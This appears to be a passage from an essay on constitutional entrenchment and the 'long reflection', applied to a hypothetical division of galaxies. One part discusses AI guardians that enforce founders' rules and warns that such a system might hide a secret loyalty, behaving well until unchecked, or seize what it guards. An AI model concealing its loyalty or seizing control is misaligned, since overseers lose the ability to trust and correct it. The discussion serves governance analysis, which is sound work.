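Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked how government by consent can be compatible with a constitutional convention that pre-empts later consent. He answered that some limits make choice possible. People need a rule for deciding before they can decide anything together, just as they need grammar to talk, and they would never get past arguing about the rule if anyone could reopen it at any moment.

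Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, rejects the comparison between a people adopting a constitution and Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. Ulysses already had an obedient crew, but a scattered population has no leader until it has rules. Holmes still thinks that powerful people gain by binding themselves. For example, a government that cannot easily default on its debts can borrow cheaply. Groups that could not abolish appeals might likewise persuade the servant-makers to join an agreement instead of fighting it.

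*Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) sets out the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's other reasons for rejecting the comparison with Ulysses. Ulysses is one man, lucid before the song and deranged during it, so his crew know which of his orders to obey. A people contains many views, and its members hold them sincerely for a long time. When the majority of 2100 overrules the majority of 2050, opinion has shifted, and nobody is entitled to call the earlier majority lucid and the later one deranged. The crew also had exact orders, whereas judges who enforce a constitution have to interpret abstract phrases and so use their own judgment. Nations do sometimes panic, but Waldron thinks a delay before the final vote would deal with that.

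János Kis accepts both differences but denies that they settle the matter. He argues that even calm, sane people who disagree need a procedure for reaching decisions, and that they have reason to commit to the one most likely to reach correct decisions. He adds that Waldron's objections would also apply to elected parliaments, whose members are a tiny part of the people and use their own judgment, yet Waldron regards parliaments as a form of self-government.

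A rule that protects appeals withstands Waldron's objection better than a rule that protects a verdict. Ulysses trusted his earlier judgment over his later one, whereas founders who keep exclusions open to appeal expect later people to know more than they do. They bind each generation only to stop it from taking the decision away from the next. But they would still overrule a later majority that decided, after ten hearings, not to give a creed endorsing torture another, and that majority would probably be right.

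### A clause beyond amendment

West Germany's Basic Law (1949) was meant to prevent a second Enabling Act. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the principles in Articles 1 and 20, the division of the country into states, or the states' part in federal lawmaking. Article 1 protects human dignity. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state, in which all public authority comes from the people and the law binds the government. Parliament can change most of the rest if two-thirds of each house agree.

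Elster points out that Article 79(3) does not include itself in its list of what cannot be amended. Read literally, it would let two-thirds of parliament delete the clause and then abolish democracy. German constitutional lawyers mostly reply that the clause protects itself by implication, since it would otherwise be useless. The Basic Law can also be lawfully replaced, because under Article 146 it ceases to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

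The Federal Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under this clause. In 1970 it upheld, by 5 votes to 3, an amendment that let the authorities tap telephones without ever telling the person concerned, and replaced court review with review by bodies that parliament appointed. In 2004, with two judges dissenting, it upheld another that allowed the police to bug homes, but it found much of the implementing statute unconstitutional. Perhaps politicians avoided amendments that the judges would reject, or perhaps no large majority has wanted to abolish democracy since 1949. The record fits both explanations, so we cannot tell from it how the clause would fare against a majority like that of 1933.

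Article 79(3) also protects substance more than procedure. The nearest equivalent for the groups dividing the future would be a permanent ban on torture. But because the clause also protects democracy, it keeps nearly every other question in German politics open.

### Asking the voters every sixteen years

Fourteen American states instead try to keep their constitutions open by requiring officials to ask voters every ten, sixteen or twenty years whether to call a convention that could rewrite the whole document. Michigan's voters rejected a convention on 3 November 2026 (Michigan Public, *Proposal 1 for constitutional convention fails in Michigan*, 2026). The state's constitution is 63 years old, and voters have repeatedly turned the question down (House, *Michigan elections*, 2026). The next vote is due in 2042.

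Other states have much the same record. The last convention that resulted from a scheduled question met in Rhode Island in 1986. A few later votes came close but failed because of the rules for what counted as a majority. In Hawaii in 1996, more people voted yes than no, but the state's highest court counted blank ballots as no votes. In Maryland in 2010, about 54 percent of those who answered said yes, but the constitution required a majority of everyone who voted in the election. Oklahoma's legislature has not asked the question since 1970, although the state constitution requires it at least every twenty years.

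The wording of the ballot question matters too. In 1970, Alaskans narrowly voted for a convention on a ballot whose question began "As required by the Constitution". The state's supreme court ruled that voters might have thought a convention was compulsory, and in a new vote in 1972 they rejected one by nearly two to one.

These votes are weak evidence of how content people are with each clause. A convention can rewrite anything, so everyone who values one clause highly has a reason to vote no. In New York in 2017, trade unions feared losing a guarantee of public pensions, conservationists feared losing a clause that keeps the state's northern forests wild, and 83 percent of voters rejected a convention. *Constitutional convention fails, Money Out of Politics approved* (Arney, 2026) reports that Michigan's voters decisively rejected a convention on the same day that they widely approved a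 separate measure limiting political contributions from utilities and government contractors.

A review of exclusions should therefore take one exclusion at a time, and each hearing should take place on its scheduled date without a vote on whether to hold it. Most voters have never met a servant-maker and would have no reason to spend time on the question, so they would reject the hearing out of indifference. Any vote should come after the evidence has been heard.

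Elster wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever put a scheduled constitutional review into practice. The closest example he mentioned was Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776, under which voters were to elect a Council of Censors every seven years to examine it and propose changes to a special convention. He also noted that Poland's constitution of 1791 planned a review every 25 years, but it lasted only about two years. Vermont, however, copied Pennsylvania's council and held regular reviews from 1785 for most of a century. The council elected in 1869 used its power of review to propose replacing the councils themselves with another method of amendment, and the convention of 1870 agreed.

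### What to make hard to change

James Madison told Jefferson that real power in the American system lay with the majority, and he doubted that written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", could restrain it. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson 2011) argues that legal entrenchment is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a rule last. Americans have greatly expanded federal power and built up the law of gender equality without changing the text of their Constitution, because courts and officials read the old words in new ways. Conversely, an ordinary law can last for generations if it creates beneficiaries who will fight to keep it, as farm subsidies do.

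Levinson nevertheless thinks that procedures tend to outlast particular outcomes. Nobody can predict what a procedure will decide in the long run, so few people know that they would be better off without it. A procedure also decides many questions, so people who lose on one can expect to win on others. He imagines a university department that splits into hostile camps and cannot agree on any appointment. Both camps may still accept the choices of an appointments committee, since each expects to get some of the people it most wants, and the alternative is a permanent fight. He does not think the argument is conclusive.

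The same reasoning applies to appeals. Suppose there are twenty groups, and nineteen of them have divided the servant-makers' 100 units among themselves, a little over 5 each. In the model of a hold, the inquiry had a 6 percent chance of finding in favour of the excluded view, so abolishing appeals would save each of the nineteen about 0.3 units on average. But each group would also lose its own way back if it were later excluded. If a group expects the inquiry to recognise an acceptable view 60 percent of the time, being able to appeal would be worth 60 units to it once excluded. It should therefore keep appeals if it sees even a 1 in 190 chance of being excluded next.

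The main danger to appeals is a faction that does not fear being excluded itself. If one faction had taken all 100 units, abolishing appeals would save it 6 units, and it would keep appeals only if it thought its own exclusion at least 10 percent likely. The founders can therefore best protect appeals by preventing any one faction from becoming that safe and by dividing excluded shares widely.

The founders have to decide how strongly to protect each part of the arrangement.

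| What they could entrench | Who would want to break it | Cost if entrenching it was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The review procedure | A faction sure that it will never need an appeal | Hearings that nobody needs |
| The reserve of unsettled galaxies | Every group, more so as the reserve gains value | Resources stand idle |
| The ban on creating servants | The servant-makers | An acceptable view stays excluded for good |
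| The ban on torture | A cruel creed | Almost nothing, by nearly everyone's lights |

This favours giving the procedure the strongest protection, because it does the least harm when it is wrong. The ban on torture could share that protection, while the ban on creating servants should stay an ordinary rule that each hearing can change. The reserve is the hardest part to protect, but appeals are of little use without it.

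Alaska has entrenched a reserve with some success. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution so that at least a quarter of the royalties from oil and minerals goes into a fund whose principal the legislature may only invest. By 2025 the fund held more than $80 billion. The protection of the principal has held, but the legislature can spend the investment earnings, and politicians have fought for years over how much of them to pay out to residents. A reserve of galaxies would also need a rule about by-products, such as the energy of unsettled stars.

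Delay may protect the procedure better than a prohibition, since it restrains a hasty majority without binding anyone for ever. Elster describes several such rules. Norway requires one parliament to propose a constitutional amendment and a later one to adopt it, with an election in between. Bulgaria requires parliament to pass some amendments on three different days, which would stop a faction only if it changed its mind within days. Suppose a hostile faction has a 30 percent chance of winning a majority at any given time. If abolishing appeals takes two votes twenty years apart, and the results are independent, its chance of succeeding falls to 9 percent. In practice the results are not independent, because a faction in power can use the interval to secure the second vote, though its opponents also have time to organise.

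### A guardian that does not die

The people who uphold a rule eventually die, and their successors interpret it a little differently. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could remove this source of change. Founders could store a detailed account of what they wanted, including their reasons and their answers to hard cases, and digital copies would lose none of it. AI systems could carry out those wishes, while other copies of the systems checked them against the original and replaced any that had drifted. Storage in many places would protect against disasters. The three think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

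Error correction makes such long periods conceivable. Suppose an institution keeps several copies of its instructions, compares them once a year and restores any copy that differs from the majority. Each copy has a 1 percent chance of corruption between checks, so a single copy would last about a century on average. With five copies, at least three must fail in the same year for the majority to be wrong, and the chance of that is about one in 100,000. With fifteen copies, at least eight must fail together, which would happen about once in 1.7 trillion years. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Extra copies give no protection against an enemy who can reach all of them at once, or against a mistake in the original.

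The groups could use such a system to protect a review. It would keep everyone out of the reserve, hold a hearing every twenty years, publish the evidence, pay the advocates and release the share if the inquiry approved. No faction could cancel the hearing by winning an election. MacAskill's worry about commitments that bind indefinitely applies to another use of the same system. Perhaps by changing one line of its instructions, the groups could have it permanently stop anyone from creating willing servants. If the ban were a mistake, the copies that would have protected the hearing date from tampering would also stop anyone from correcting it.

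A guard strong enough to keep every group out of one galaxy could also seize the rest. In the model, a hold with no risk of breakout was worth 5 units. If twenty groups each have a share worth 100 units, they put 2,000 units at risk to protect those 5, so the guard is worth building only if the chance that it seizes everything is below one in 400. But if the groups are going to build such a guard anyway to enforce their other agreements, adding a review date to its duties creates little extra risk.

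### Who holds the keys

Unless somebody can change the guard's instructions, the founders' mistakes will last as long as the guard does. According to Forethought's essay on improving the future, the governing board of whatever project first built superintelligent AI would by default have the last word, both where the system's constitution was unclear and when someone wanted to change it. The essay also warns that the makers of an AI system could train it to serve one leader instead of an institution, or give it a secret loyalty that others could not detect. It recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, limiting even senior executives' access, and having several branches of government oversee the work.

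The groups could also divide the key itself. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret number so that only a large enough group of holders can recover it. In the simplest case, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere, but any two points determine the line. By using a suitable curve instead of a line, the founders could require any fifteen of twenty holders.

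ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, protects one of the internet's master keys with a similar rule. Seven volunteers from around the world are assigned to each of its two secure sites, and at least three must attend before anyone can use the key. In February 2020 ICANN postponed a ceremony for using the key because the lock on a safe failed.

Dividing keys among many holders guards against theft but can also make change impossible. If fifteen of twenty holders must agree, six can block any change by refusing, losing their keys or dying without heirs. If each holder has a 20 percent chance of being unavailable, the chance that six or more are unavailable is about 20 percent. If each has a 30 percent chance, it is about 58 percent. Over thousands of years, many of the groups holding keys would merge or disappear, so the holders need a way to replace one another. The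 hearings should go ahead without any keys, which should be needed only to cancel a hearing or rewrite the rules.

A faction can capture the method for replacing holders. The constitution of Honduras (1982) limited presidents to a single term, prohibited amending that limit, and required any official who proposed changing it to lose office immediately. In December 2012 the Honduran congress, whose president was Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the constitutional chamber of the supreme court and appointed replacements. Hernández became the country's president in 2014. In 2015 the chamber ruled that the limit could not be applied, and in 2017 he won a second term in a disputed election. His allies never amended the clause, but they had replaced most of the judges who interpreted it.

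An honest guardian can also misread its orders. Waldron's example is a drinker at a party who gives a friend his car keys and tells him not to return them before morning. If the drinker's child falls seriously ill that night, the friend must either break the order or follow it in a case that neither of them had in mind. Judges sometimes read their powers broadly. In 1973 India's Supreme Court decided, by 7 votes to 6, that parliament could not amend away the constitution's "basic structure", although no clause said so. Many Indians are glad of the ruling, but a guardian that can find new permanent rules in this way can also find bad ones.

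An AI system might follow its orders too literally. If the founders told it to keep the question of the servants open, it might refuse ever to release the galaxy, since settling the galaxy would close the question. If they told it only to hold a hearing every twenty years, it might repeat the previous verdict each time without reconsidering it. The founders could reduce both risks by giving the guard orders like those Ulysses gave his crew: open the hearing on this date, let these people speak, release this share if the inquiry approves, and do nothing else. Dates and quantities need much less interpretation than "dignity" or "basic structure", so such orders partly answer Waldron's complaint that guardians end up deciding for themselves. The people at the hearing would still have to interpret the moral question, and the guard should have no vote there.

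Such orders would still leave gaps, for instance if the excluded group split into two rival groups that both claimed the share. The guard should then ask the key-holders and meanwhile leave the share where it is. The groups could also test the guard on something small, such as the licence for a few hundred servants, while they could still switch it off. If the guard held three hearings on time, that would be some reason to trust it with a fourth, although a system with a secret loyalty would behave just as well until it no longer had to.

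## Leaving the decision to a long reflection

A guard with exact orders could open a hearing on time, but the people there would still have to work out whether willing servitude is wrong. Some philosophers think humanity should spend thousands of years on questions like this, and do nothing irreversible on a cosmic scale until it has answered them. They call this period the long reflection. It goes further than a hold on one galaxy, because it would postpone nearly every large moral choice at once.

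### Ten billion people, ten thousand years

According to EA Forum's *Long reflection*, Ord's plan in *The Precipice* has three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or some other permanent catastrophe is very low. During the long reflection, people then take their time to consider which future would be best, and only afterwards start building it.

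A 2019 research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute describes a period in which a civilisation, perhaps with improved mental abilities, devotes itself to working out "what is ultimately of value". The agenda leaves open whether humanity will ever need such a period and how to organise one.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects two interviews in which MacAskill describes the idea more fully. He imagines ten billion people, far more intelligent and better informed than people today, debating for 10,000 years while nobody moves to the stars. He thinks this pause would be as sensible for a civilisation that may last billions of years as taking time to choose a career is for a young person. He wants the pause because thoughtful people have been confident and badly wrong. Aristotle, for example, worked hard at ethics and still defended slavery, arguing that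 some people could not live well without it.

MacAskill sets two main conditions for a long reflection. Extinction risk has to be close to zero, and people have to keep as much as possible open to change, including their method of moral reasoning. Meanwhile they can increase things that seem good on almost any view, such as knowledge, empathy and free time.

Proposed lengths for the long reflection differ by a factor of thousands. In the model of a hold, holding beat exclusion only if the total risk of breakout stayed below about 5.8 percent, so a longer wait requires a lower risk per year.

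| Source | Proposed length | Length used in the calculation | Highest yearly risk of breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020) | Centuries or more | 300 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Wei Dai (2019) | Thousands or millions of years | 3,000 years | 1 in 50,000 |
| Global Priorities Institute (2019) | Perhaps tens of thousands of years | 30,000 years | 1 in 500,000 |
| MacAskill (2018) | Perhaps a million years | 1,000,000 years | 1 in 17 million |

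The loss of reachable galaxies as the universe expands is no reason to hurry, even on the longest of these timescales. But to keep the same total risk of failure, safeguards that must last a million years need a yearly chance of failure more than 3,000 times lower than safeguards that must last three centuries.

### Higher ground

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of viatopia, his name for a society that can steer itself towards a near-best future. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he proposes viatopia as the aim for the transition to superintelligence. He compares it to high ground that lost adventurers should climb to even if they do not know where they ought to go. Descartes advised travellers lost in a forest to pick a direction and keep to it, which is good advice when there is no high ground to climb.

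MacAskill rejects two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but the utopias of past generations mostly look terrible now. Protopians (the writer Kevin Kelly's term) solve the most urgent problems one by one. MacAskill sees a lot in favour of this, but he expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once, and people will need some way to decide which to solve first.

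MacAskill describes a viatopia by adapting the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things a rational person wants whatever else she wants. For a society, these might include wealth, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to trade and avoid war. MacAskill also wants people to keep a wide variety of futures possible, structure debate so that better arguments win over time, and make these arrangements hard to overturn. He calls the list provisional.

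Groups in a viatopia could settle some galaxies and hold others back, so not everybody would have to stop and think for 10,000 years. But two of MacAskill's conditions, which he does not rank, can conflict when a value system is abhorrent. Keeping many futures possible favours leaving the servant-makers a way back, while stability may require taking away a dangerous group's means of upsetting the arrangement.

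Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, thinks the phrase "long reflection" wrongly suggests that people need only more time. His *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) argues that humans are bad at philosophy, do not realise how bad they are, are easy to manipulate, and care a great deal about status but seldom admit it. He wants humanity to work on these flaws for a long time before it builds very powerful AI. Concern for status is a particular worry when deciding which values to exclude, because judges who want their colleagues' respect have a reason to condemn whatever their colleagues abhor.

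Ord replied to Dai that he sees the two ideas as parts of the same project. He has in mind a reflection that would ideally take thousands of years and would come before superintelligence, although companies are already racing to build it. He would be cautious about giving the reflection a formal structure, since people could get stuck in a badly designed one. He is optimistic because moral ideas have improved over the past three thousand years, even though few people had the freedom to think about them.

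### A pause that might never end

The economist Robin Hanson criticized the proposal in a blog post, *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021). He points out that ordinary change is often irreversible in practice. Many people make small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades these add up to something that society could undo only with enormous effort. Cities came to be built around cars in this way, without anyone voting for it. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war does, and Hanson thinks it would amount to a world government.

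He also doubts that the pause would end. People would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever by refusing to agree.

Ord calls this a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. Only radical steps would wait, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and people could take each step once they judged it safe enough. Still, Hanson's reading is understandable, because MacAskill talked of 10,000 years without "really trying to actually build civilization in one particular way".

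Ord's version is much easier to enforce, since inspectors can see a launch site more easily than a gradual change in customs. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few limited areas for a limited time, and a hold on some disputed galaxies is close to that. But slow, unplanned change would continue during the reflection and shape the people who deliver the verdict. If every household spent three centuries with robots that seemed delighted to serve, the servant-makers' request might come to look harmless without anyone having argued for it. Hanson's worry about a veto is realistic, as the whaling moratorium shows.

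In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Felix Stocker questions whether a society could sustain a long reflection for 10,000 years without harming people or the environment, and whether there is a single best future for it to find. He also doubts that humanity could remove the great risks before making large decisions. Removing them would probably require irreversible choices about global government, space settlement and human enhancement, which are the choices the reflection is meant to postpone. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as the central paradox of the idea.

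The paradox affects exclusion. Suppose a group threatens to create billions of suffering minds. The others would have to disarm it before the reflection could safely begin, without having reflected on whether they should. Ord concedes that removing every trap first and reflecting afterwards is a simplification. Dai goes further and thinks nobody can secure the process until people have largely corrected their flaws, since they might end it early out of overconfidence. Either way, some exclusions have to come before the reflection. Judges could exclude only acts, such as the threat, and list these exclusions as the first questions for the reflection to reopen.

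Stocker also suspects that moral philosophy needs real situations to work on. Other critics make a similar point about stagnation. A firm that misunderstands its customers loses money, and an army that misjudges its enemy loses battles, but a society that only debates has no such check. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay defending a faster version of the proposal, adds that a hundred-step argument whose steps are each 99 percent reliable is sound only 37 percent of the time. The commenter favors reflecting while expanding into space, which for a disputed practice would mean finding out whether it is wrong by doing it on a large scale.

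MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) offers a milder check. He wants many different societies to exist during the reflection and people to move fairly freely between them, because migration gives some evidence of which societies are better. He would also prevent any one culture from dominating, perhaps by limiting each country's population. But a country at its limit would have to turn migrants away, and migration would then be much weaker evidence of where people want to live. The test would also fail for the servants, because minds built to love their work would stay whether or not their makers had wronged them.

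### A seat for the servant-makers

If the other groups bar the servant-makers from the reflection, they prejudge its result, but letting the servant-makers in gives them a chance to manipulate it.

In his book, MacAskill suggests restricting methods of persuasion. He would discourage lying, "bullshitting" and brainwashing, and forbid them especially to people in power. Under this rule, people of any creed could take part if they argued honestly. But the rule would prevent only crude manipulation. Dai worries about flattery, hero worship and philosophical arguments that merely sound plausible. In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider ideas that people are likely to adopt if they think about them, and that are so resistant to doubt that nobody who adopts them gives them up.

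The model of a hold gives a rough idea of how much manipulation is tolerable. Suppose that without the servant-makers nobody could state their case properly, so the inquiry's chance of recognising an acceptable view would fall from 60 to 30 percent. Admitting them then gains 3 units, while each percentage point added to the chance of approving an abhorrent view loses 0.9. So the judges should admit them unless their presence would raise that chance by more than about 3.3 points. For a creed with only a 1 percent chance of being acceptable, the limit is 0.3 points. Judges could reasonably let the servant-makers argue in person and ask the torture creed for a written statement.

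A small experiment gives some support for letting people who disagree talk to each other. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers scored proposals for AI safety research. Four researchers scored each set alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Afterwards, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68 percent of the time. Each pair talked only among themselves, so partners giving in to each other cannot explain the whole gain, though part of it comes from dropping the less confident answers. Some of the original disagreements came from misreading the text.

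The stakes were low, and the researchers shared a profession and most of its values. People who hate each other's way of life may gain less from talking. But misreadings are probably more common between hostile groups, and judges can't discover that they have misread the servant-makers if they never meet them.

The servant-makers could take part by speaking, questioning witnesses and answering their opponents, while people with nothing to gain from the disputed galaxies gave the verdict. Neither they nor any group that would receive the servant-makers' share if the exclusion stood could then be judges. Impartial judges would be hard to find if all the groups were dividing up the galaxies, so some might have to give up their own claims first.

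### A walk of a hundred miles

Many people hope that anyone who thought for long enough, with good information, would reach the same moral conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would probably work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and mostly achieve it.

There are reasons for the hope. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moral views on slavery, democracy and the position of women have improved. Much apparent moral disagreement comes from factual errors or bad logic, and superintelligent advisers could correct both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared the greatest human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, which suggests that better thinkers could settle questions we cannot.

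Moorhouse and MacAskill find these reasons weak. People agree about health and wealth largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology supplies plenty of both, people will pursue what they value for its own sake, which differs from person to person. Someone who cares only about pleasure might aim for unbroken bliss. A person who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants would see almost no value in that life, because whoever lived it would hardly want anything.

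Past moral progress is also less reassuring than it looks. Moral change will always look like progress to the people it produced. The progress may also have depended on industrial economies that needed educated workers, and AI could make those workers unnecessary. On some views, the world has become worse in important ways. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but in 2025 people slaughtered more than 70 billion land animals raised in factory farms.

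Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who leave the same spot in directions five degrees apart are less than a metre apart after ten metres and almost nine miles apart after a hundred miles. So agreement today is weak evidence of where long reflection would lead. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* notes that even the order of reading matters, because what a person learns first affects how she understands everything after it.

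Superintelligent advice would not remove this problem. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might choose their AI systems in the same way. They might also refuse advice they could not understand. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare giving such advice to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

They then ask whether it matters if moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If such truths exist, most people would probably find them strange or even alien, and might learn them without wanting to act on them, or avoid learning them. If there are no such truths, the best remaining standard is what each person would accept after ideal reflection, and people with different starting points have little reason to reach the same views. Ethics leaves too many questions open for that, such as what well-being consists of, how to trade one good against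 another, and how much to trust an intuition that conflicts with a simple theory. If two people had a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each such question, they would agree on all of ten questions 35 percent of the time, and on all of thirty only 4 percent of the time.

This is a strong argument against expecting everyone to agree on the best possible future, but judging that a value should be excluded requires much less agreement. People can agree that a cruel creed should not have a galaxy without settling which experiences are best. The servants are a harder case, because Petersen and Bales disagree about how to weigh autonomy against joy and about whether an act can be wrong when it leaves nobody worse off. If the verdict depended on three such questions, the two people in the example would agree on all three 73 percent of the time. A long reflection would probably confirm the condemnation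 of torture, which few people doubt now, but might well leave the case of the servants in dispute.

### Calling it finished

Somebody also has to declare the reflection over. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* lists this as an open problem and suggests that solving it may take godlike oversight or institutions that nobody knows how to build.

The obvious danger is that one side will end the reflection at a moment that suits it. Suppose the judges review an abhorrent view every twenty years and wrongly favour it 5 percent of the time. If its supporters could end the reflection as soon as a review favoured the view, they would have a 64 percent chance of success within twenty reviews. If the judges had to favour the view twice in a row, the chance would fall to about 4 percent, as long as a mistake in one review did not make a mistake in the next more likely. An acceptable view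 that each review approved 60 percent of the time would almost certainly still meet this requirement. Opponents should likewise need two refusals in a row to end the reflection.

Judges could also end the reflection when opinions stop changing. But opinions can settle for bad reasons, for instance because a view's last advocates have died or because everybody consults the same AI system. Stable opinion means more when it appears separately in societies that started from different beliefs and had little contact with each other. The opinions of people who had lived near the licensed servants should also count for more than those of people who had only read about them, given Stocker's demand for real situations.

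If the reflection ends in disagreement, MacAskill expects a compromise in which part of civilisation pursues art and human flourishing and other parts pursue something like pure bliss. He has also considered skipping the debate, dividing the universe equally among everyone alive, and letting people trade. He guessed that each person might get a thousand galaxies, though Ord's figure of 20 billion reachable galaxies implies about two. He thought such a division would turn out fairly well but worried that, if there is a correct moral view, many people would miss it.

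He added that if very well-informed people still disagreed after a vast amount of time, he would become more doubtful that a correct answer exists. The other groups could then no longer tell the servant-makers that they had found out servitude is wrong, only that they hate it. Payment would be a fairer way to settle the matter than a verdict excluding servitude, and the groups that minded most could pay the servant-makers to do something else with their galaxy.

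A stubborn group could exploit this by never agreeing, so the judges should ignore disagreement that comes only from the view's original believers. If people who began with no stake in the question were still evenly split about the servants after centuries of study, the model would give inclusion and exclusion the same score, and a small share with inspections would be a reasonable compromise. If only the torture creed's own members still defended it, the exclusion should stand.

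### Asking the machines

*For A Deep Reflection* holds that AI could make the wait much shorter. Once AI systems can do most intellectual work, they might make more progress in a few years than humans could in a thousand. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly imagine that each person could run billions of simulations of how she would think after millions of years of reflection, starting from different assumptions each time.

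How much time AI would save depends on how much of the work it can speed up. If it speeds up 99 percent of a 10,000-year reflection a thousandfold, and the rest has to happen at human speed, the whole reflection takes about 110 years. If 10 percent has to happen at human speed, it takes about 1,000 years. The slow part would include judges reading and arguing, and people living with the results of an experiment. If the servants were digital, they could live through centuries in a single year, so evidence about whether they came to resent their work might arrive quickly.

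A shorter wait would also make a hold much safer. In the model, a reflection of 110 years allows a yearly breakout risk of about 1 in 1,800, while one of 10,000 years allows only about 1 in 170,000.

It is less clear whether AI can do this kind of thinking well. AI is strongest where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics, where a trained person or a proof-checking program can confirm that a proof works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had already helped solve long-open mathematical problems.

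AI systems do much worse when the only standard is good judgment. In the *TASTE* study, models had to pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. Baig and colleagues report that almost none of the models did clearly better than guessing, not even Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points.

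The comparison may be unfair to the models because the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss and revise their answers. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the models did little thinking either. Fable 5 also did better, scoring 69 percent, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

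METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, came closer to philosophy when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. One of its five tasks used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Tests like this and *TASTE* measure agreement with human judges because these questions have no other standard. This is a serious limit for ethics. If most raters in 1850 had accepted slavery, a model would have had to accept it too to score 100 percent. A model trained to match today's experts' views on the servants would reproduce whatever mistakes the long reflection was meant to find.

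MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would have them produce arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, and leave people to decide what to believe. People might hand decisions over to AI gradually, over a very long time. This is somewhat slower than letting AI systems decide, but people can check an argument step by step even when they can't check its conclusion directly. An AI system that found an overlooked premise in Bales's case against servitude, or in Petersen's case for it, would be useful even if its own opinion were worthless.

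Its opinion on the servants would be especially hard to trust. Companies train AI assistants to be helpful and to seem glad to help, so an assistant that sees nothing wrong with minds built to enjoy serving may only be repeating its training. An assistant that objected might also have picked up the objection from its makers. Judges could put the question to systems that rival groups had trained for different purposes, and look for arguments that persuaded the systems whose makers had hoped for the opposite answer.
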